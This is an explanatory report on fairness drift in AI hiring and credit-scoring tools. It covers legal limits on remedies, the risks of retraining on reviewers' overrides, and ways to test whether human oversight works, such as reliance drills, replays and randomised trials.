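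The opinion does not bind private employers, as Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* notes, but it shows how the government may act. The EEOC also voted on 30 June 2026 to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Employers can therefore no longer defend a measure that considers race or sex by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

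Lenders face similar limits. Under the CFPB's rule, published in April 2026 and due to take effect that July, age is the only protected trait that a credit-scoring system may use as a variable. Lenders also may not use a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected trait in order to help or harm a group. They may collect some otherwise forbidden information to test themselves for discrimination, including gaps between groups, but they may not use it to judge applicants, so they cannot use it to set a separate cut-off for each group.

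Under the same rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover unequal effects alone, so a lender under that Act has less legal reason to correct a gap. Mortgage lenders still have a legal reason to do so, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act does cover unequal effects. Lenders could once also address such gaps through special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but under the rule they may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies, according to the regulator's summary, the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. In August 2026, seven federal agencies withdrew guidance that had encouraged such programmes, according to Volkova (2026), in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

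The rule may not last. Two organisations, including the National Urban League, challenged it in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to a press release from one of the groups representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

European law also restricts automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Article 4a of the AI Act permits the use of sensitive data to correct bias, but the correction itself may still be unlawful.

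The safest remedies correct an error and apply to everyone. For example, if a college has improved its teaching, the employer can stop marking down that college's graduates, whatever their group. The employer should record that the old rule had become inaccurate and the evidence for this, because its reason for the change could matter in court.

Applying a remedy to everyone can take a lot of staff time. If reviewers reconsidered all 712 rejected applicants and were as accurate as those in the override example, they would add about 156 people from group A and 45 from group B, assuming group B still has 100 qualified applicants. The gap would shrink from six points to three, but the reviewers would spend 178 hours reading, and the employer would have about 200 more people to interview each month.

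### Retraining and random acceptance

Retraining works well when the relationship between applicants' details and outcomes has changed, because the model can learn the new relationship from recent outcomes. It works less well for a small group. In the running example, three months produce 720 selected people from group A and 144 from group B, so the new model would mostly reflect group A. In Davis and colleagues' study of veterans' surgery, updates fitted to all patients helped overall performance more than fairness.

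Retraining also doesn't solve the problem of selective labels, because the new data still lack outcomes for rejected applicants. One way to get those outcomes is to accept a random sample of the applicants the system would reject and see how they do.

The choice of which rejected applicants to accept has to be random. If reviewers pick the most promising files, the people they pick will do better than rejected applicants in general, and the tool will look harsher than it is. The employer must also record each person's chance of being picked. If it accepts one rejected applicant in ten, each person accepted should count as ten people when it retrains the model.

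In hiring, the employer could interview a random 5% of all rejected applicants. This would add 36 interviews a month, about eight of them with people from group B. If interviews reliably showed who was qualified, the employer would need about ten months to interview the 75 people from group B required to distinguish the two explanations. Interviewing 10% would halve the wait but double the number of extra interviews each month.

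The cost to a lender depends on which applicants it chooses. In the earlier credit example, only 70 of the 590 people rejected from group B would repay. To estimate that share to within five percentage points, the lender would have to lend to about 160 of these people at random, and about 140 of them would default. These loans would lose the lender money and be cruel to the borrowers.

Random loans cost much less when they go to applicants near the cut-off. The lender that stopped lending to a group after one unlucky quarter needed only 80% of borrowers to repay, and 84% of the group would have done so. Fifty trial loans to the group would result in about eight defaults, fewer than the ten the lender could afford, so the experiment would pay for itself. If only 76% would repay, the lender would have been right to stop, but the trial would result in about 12 defaults, just two more than it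 could afford. However, loans near the cut-off don't show how likely people far below it are to repay.

### Overrides as training data

Reviewers' overrides may supply some of the missing information with less effort, but a tool retrained on them can also learn the reviewers' own bias. If experienced recruiters keep overriding the tool's rejections of graduates from one college, the retrained tool could learn to select those graduates. The overrides record what the recruiters decided, not how the applicants would have performed in the job.

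In the earlier log, reviewers changed only the recommendations for group B, cutting them from 48 to 42 by rejecting eight people and adding two. If the employer retrains the tool to reproduce the final decisions, the tool will recommend only 42 people from group B. If the reviewers again reject one in six and add two, 37 remain, and another round of retraining and review leaves about 33. Group B's selection rate has then fallen from 24% to 16%, although the reviewers' behaviour hasn't changed, because each retraining builds their previous corrections into the recommendations that they then correct again.

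The same risk exists in lending. The CFPB warns in its commentary that unequal treatment can arise when a lender combines a scoring system with individual discretion. Retraining the system on discretionary decisions would build any such treatment into the scores.

An employer can reduce the danger by keeping overrides out of the training data until someone has checked them:

- **Log them separately.** Besides the entries described earlier, the log should record any later outcome, and whether the reviewer was judging the applicant or trying to reach a target such as 12 more people from group B.
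- **Sample both kinds of decision.** The employer should draw random overrides from each group, including people the reviewers added and people they removed. It also needs some recommendations that the reviewers accepted, since a biased reviewer may wrongly accept a rejection as well as wrongly override a selection.
- **Get a second opinion.** Recruiters who haven't used the tool should judge the sampled files without seeing the score, the earlier decision or, where possible, the applicant's group. If they agree with 80% of the overrides that removed people from group A but only 50% of those that removed people from group B, the overrides aren't safe to learn from.
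- **Train two versions.** One learns from the overrides and the other doesn't. The employer runs both on the same saved applications, and if a gap appears only in the version with overrides, it leaves them out.

The second opinion is particularly important for people the reviewers removed, because there will be no job performance to show whether the decision was right, as there may be for people they added. In the example above, reviewers override only ten recommendations for group B each month, so collecting 50 would take five months. An employer that retrains every month would be training on overrides long before it had enough of them to check.

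## Testing whether the oversight works

An employer can appoint overseers, train them and keep a log, and still not know whether they catch biased recommendations. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that most employers it spoke to thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study of a hiring manager who has been trained to review every score, yet concentrates on candidates marked green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as fully automated. A tool that has drifted against group B does most of its harm through such rejections.

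*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers detect and correct errors. A checklist asks, for example, whether the overseer has had training and whether the system has a stop button. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can tick every box without its oversight working. Gaube and colleagues instead define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe.

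### Planting mistakes in the tool's advice

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing case reviewers directly with reliance drills, in which an organisation secretly puts mistakes into an AI's advice and checks whether people reject them. The paper defines over-reliance as following an AI's advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone.

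To run a drill in hiring, the employer could take old applications from people whom experienced recruiters had judged qualified without seeing the tool's output. It would change the names, mark the applications as rejected by the tool, and mix them into the reviewers' normal work. A reviewer who tries to invite one of these people has caught the mistake, and the employer would then withdraw the application.

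If reviewers catch 60% of 96 planted mistakes, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 96) = 0.098, or about 10 percentage points

To find out why reviewers missed the other 40%, the employer can give them 96 similar files with no recommendation. If they select 80% of these applicants, about half of the misses came from following the tool and the rest from failing to recognise a qualified applicant. The employer also needs about 96 correct rejections, as in the practice sets for training.

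Hunter and colleagues give the example of planting a mistake in one of every thousand emails that an AI drafts for doctors. At that rate, an employer with 1,000 applications a month would need eight years to plant 96. Planting ten a month would take just under ten months, but each of the ten reviewers would see only nine or ten, and one person's catch rate would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. A drill of this size can be used to measure the team's performance but not to rank its members fairly.

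Companies already run similar tests when they send staff fake scam emails. The ICO's *Human review* and the Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) also suggest such tests, under the name "mystery shopping". But there is little evidence that these tests make people rely on AI more sensibly. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students that would examine this, but they didn't run it.

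### Replaying a year with a planted fall

A good result in a drill doesn't show that anyone would notice drift. Suppose reviewers read every rejection and catch 60% of the wrong ones in both groups. At launch, the tool rejects 50 of group B's 100 qualified applicants each month and the reviewers reverse 30 of those rejections, so 80 applicants get through. Later, the tool rejects 60 and the reviewers reverse 36, so 76 get through. In group A, 80% of qualified applicants still get through. The reviewers have reduced a ten-point equal-opportunity gap to four points, but their catch rate is still 60%, and none of them has any reason to report a change.

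To test for drift, the employer has to plant a change in the totals. It can take a year of saved records, choose a starting month without telling the system monitor, and from that month on change 12 of the tool's 60 monthly recommendations for group B into rejections. The monitor then receives the figures one month at a time, with the same charts as in normal work, and may ask reviewers to read rejected files, as in a real investigation.

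The employer times each stage. The table shows the case where the cumulative-sum chart raises its alarm after four months, the average delay for a gap of this size, and the repair is in place two months later.

| Stage | Time | People from group B who would have lost a place |
|---|---|---|
| From the fall to the alarm | 4 months | 48 |
| From the alarm to a decision | 2 weeks | 6 |
| From the decision to a working repair | 6 weeks | 18 |
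| Total | 6 months | 72 |

If two overseers each wait three months for the other to act, another 36 people lose a place. A computer replay can get through a year of charts in an afternoon, but it can't measure delays like this. So the employer also needs an occasional live rehearsal, in which an alarm arrives on an ordinary working day and someone records how long the responsible person takes to decide. The employer should stop the rehearsal before anyone changes the real system.

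One replay proves little, because chance affects when the alarm goes off. Even if the monitor responds correctly in 18 of 20 replays, the true success rate could be from about 68% to 99%. Some replays should contain no change, and others should contain a fall that the tool didn't cause, as in the monitors' training.

The planted changes should also vary in size and speed, since a monitor who catches a sudden six-point fall may miss a decline of half a point a month. Langer and colleagues ask whether a fairness monitoring tool has succeeded if it detects only one kind of violation, and the same question applies to the people who use it. Nobody seems to have published results from a replay test of fairness drift.

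### People alone, AI alone and both together

Drills and replays show whether overseers notice problems, but not whether the arrangement is fairer than the alternatives. To find out, the employer has to compare each group's results when the AI decides alone, when people decide alone, and when people decide with the AI. The figures below are invented, and each column covers 1,000 similar applicants.

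| | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A (800 applicants) | 240 (30%) | 224 (28%) | 240 (30%) |
| Selected from group B (200 applicants) | 48 (24%) | 52 (26%) | 50 (25%) |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Qualified people selected from group A | 200 | 180 | 208 |
| Qualified people selected from group B | 40 | 43 | 43 |

People using the AI select 251 qualified applicants, more than either would alone. An employer that looked only at this total would miss that, compared with people working alone, they select 28 more qualified applicants from group A and no more from group B. The reviewers reduce the tool's six-point gap in selection rates by only one point.

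The employer should show reviewers the tool's advice on a randomly chosen set of applications. At Jobindex, recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, so the jobs with and without it weren't comparable.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that random assignment also gets around part of the selective-labels problem. If the employer divides applications at random, both halves should contain about the same number of qualified people. If people with the AI select 28 more qualified applicants than people without it, they must also have missed about 28 fewer, whatever the total was. To reliably detect a difference that small, the employer would need about 3,600 applications in each half, or seven months' worth, and then time to see how the recruits perform.

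The method can't measure the AI alone as precisely. When reviewers reject someone the tool would have selected, nobody learns how that person would have done in the job, so the employer can calculate only a range for the tool's error rate. The tool's selection rates are easier to calculate because the log contains every recommendation.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between releasing a person on a promise to return and demanding cash bail. In a random half of the hearings, the judge saw a recommendation based on the person's age and criminal record. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 76% of hearings when it was shown and 70% when it was hidden, but seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate. Following the recommendation every time would have been less accurate than the judge's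 own decisions, partly because it would have meant cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble if released.

The judge still departed from the advice in about a quarter of the hearings where it was visible, but an override rate can't show whether the overrides were right. The Dutch authority treats it only as a starting point for further investigation. The rate is more useful to an employer when broken down by group, reviewer and direction. Two reviewers might each override 10% of recommendations, but one could be adding qualified people from both groups while the other adds people from group A and removes people from group B.

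Collecting enough data for these breakdowns takes a long time. Each reviewer sees 20 group B applicants a month, and the tool rejects about 15 of them, or 182 a year. If a reviewer overrides 10% of those rejections, the margin of error after a year is still about four percentage points.

### Effects that change with use

A comparison that is accurate when the employer makes it can be wrong a year later, because reviewers change as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of AI assistance had taken this into account. They propose measuring four effects, which the invented results below illustrate. In this example, all the reviewers judge applications in the same month, a year after the employer introduced the tool.

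| Reviewers | Share of qualified applicants they select |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 45% |
| Got the tool this month | 53% |
| Had the tool all year | 43% |
| Had the tool until this month, then lost it | 41% |

- The immediate effect is the benefit to a newcomer: 53 − 45 = +8 points.
- The habituation effect is what a year of use adds or takes away: 43 − 53 = −10 points.
- The global effect is the sum of those two: 43 − 45 = −2 points.
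- The skilling effect is the change in how well people work without the tool after using it: 41 − 45 = −4 points.

A one-week experiment would show the eight-point benefit but not the later harm. The employer should calculate the effects separately for each group, since reviewers could get used to the tool's errors about group B while its advice on group A stays useful.

Randomising each application separately, as in the bail trial, doesn't solve this problem. Suppose long use makes reviewers 20 percentage points more likely to follow the tool. If the effect is proportional to exposure, reviewers who see the tool's advice on only half of their files would become only 10 points more likely to follow it. The trial would then underestimate how often they'd accept its wrong rejections in normal use.

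Wang and Baiocchi instead assign each reviewer to a schedule. Some always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. This design can also help separate a change in the reviewers from a change in the applicants. Suppose the tool gave reviewers who were new to it a ten-point benefit in the first month, but gives newcomers only eight points a year later. Habituation can't explain that two-point fall, because these reviewers hadn't used the tool before. A change in who applies could explain it, as could reviewers' growing experience of the job. The further ten-point loss among long-term users comes from habituation.

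However, the design needs many people. A 12-month trial has 24 different schedules, so the employer's ten reviewers couldn't fill them even with one person on each. The results are also noisier than when each decision is randomised. In one set of simulations, where people increasingly followed the AI, the new design needed at least 175 decision-makers to give the more accurate estimate of the global effect if past use had a strong influence, and about 3,700 if it had a weak one. Few employers could run such a trial, though a provider with many customers might. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays fixed, so the trial would need a different analysis if the provider retrained the tool while it was running.

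### Whether the law should require tests

Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for effective human oversight but doesn't require anyone to measure whether oversight is effective. Before the Act was adopted, the economist Johannes Walter proposed in *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023) that tests of oversight be part of the assessment that high-risk systems must pass. At a minimum, a test would compare the results under human oversight with those the system would have produced alone.

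Walter's case rests on evidence that oversight often fails and that plausible improvements may not work. In an experiment Walter ran with Biermann and Horton, more participants recognised a biased algorithm when they had an explanation of how it worked, but their decisions didn't improve on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both their recognition of the bias and their decisions. An organisation that assumed explanations were enough would need to test its oversight to discover that they weren't.

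Walter has given two answers about what should happen when oversight fails a test. In the policy brief, Walter says regulators should limit or prohibit human oversight that doesn't prevent harm. In an article in The Parliament Magazine, Walter says nobody should use a system in its current form if oversight can't prevent its biases. The second answer protects applicants better, because removing an ineffective reviewer leaves the biased tool in place.

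The cost of experiments is a serious objection. Langer and colleagues point out that good experiments need specialist staff, that results from one workplace may not apply in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat them. They suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment only if the result is unclear. But a checklist might have given the ICO's hiring manager a clear pass. It would be better to run an experiment when the results show a warning sign, such as reviewers almost never overriding a rejection.

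Some tests also take much less time than others. The drill described above requires 72 hours of reading (288 files at 15 minutes each), while assessing every application without the tool would take 3,000 hours a year. The law could reasonably require employers to run drills and replays, and leave long trials to providers. It would also have to set a pass mark in advance because, as Langer and colleagues warn, almost any arrangement can look compliant without a concrete standard.

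Drills also require deceiving staff. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that employees may become anxious, distrust good advice or turn to unmonitored AI tools. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to challenge an algorithm. It cites Polish employment offices, where staff rarely corrected the system because they knew it recorded every correction and they feared punishment. An employer can reduce these risks by telling staff that drills will happen but not when, explaining the results afterwards and reporting them only for the team as a whole.

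The strongest objection is that real applicants could lose a job or a loan because of a planted mistake. Hunter and colleagues advise moving a drill to a training environment if the organisation can't be sure of stopping an error before it does harm. Hiring and lending decisions rarely have to be made within minutes, so organisations can use old or invented files and intercept the decisions. A trial that compares people working with and without the AI can't avoid affecting real applicants so easily, because some of them go through a different process from others. That is defensible while nobody knows which process is fairer. Once the results show that one process puts group B at an unfair disadvantage, the employer should stop using it, even if the trial isn't finished.
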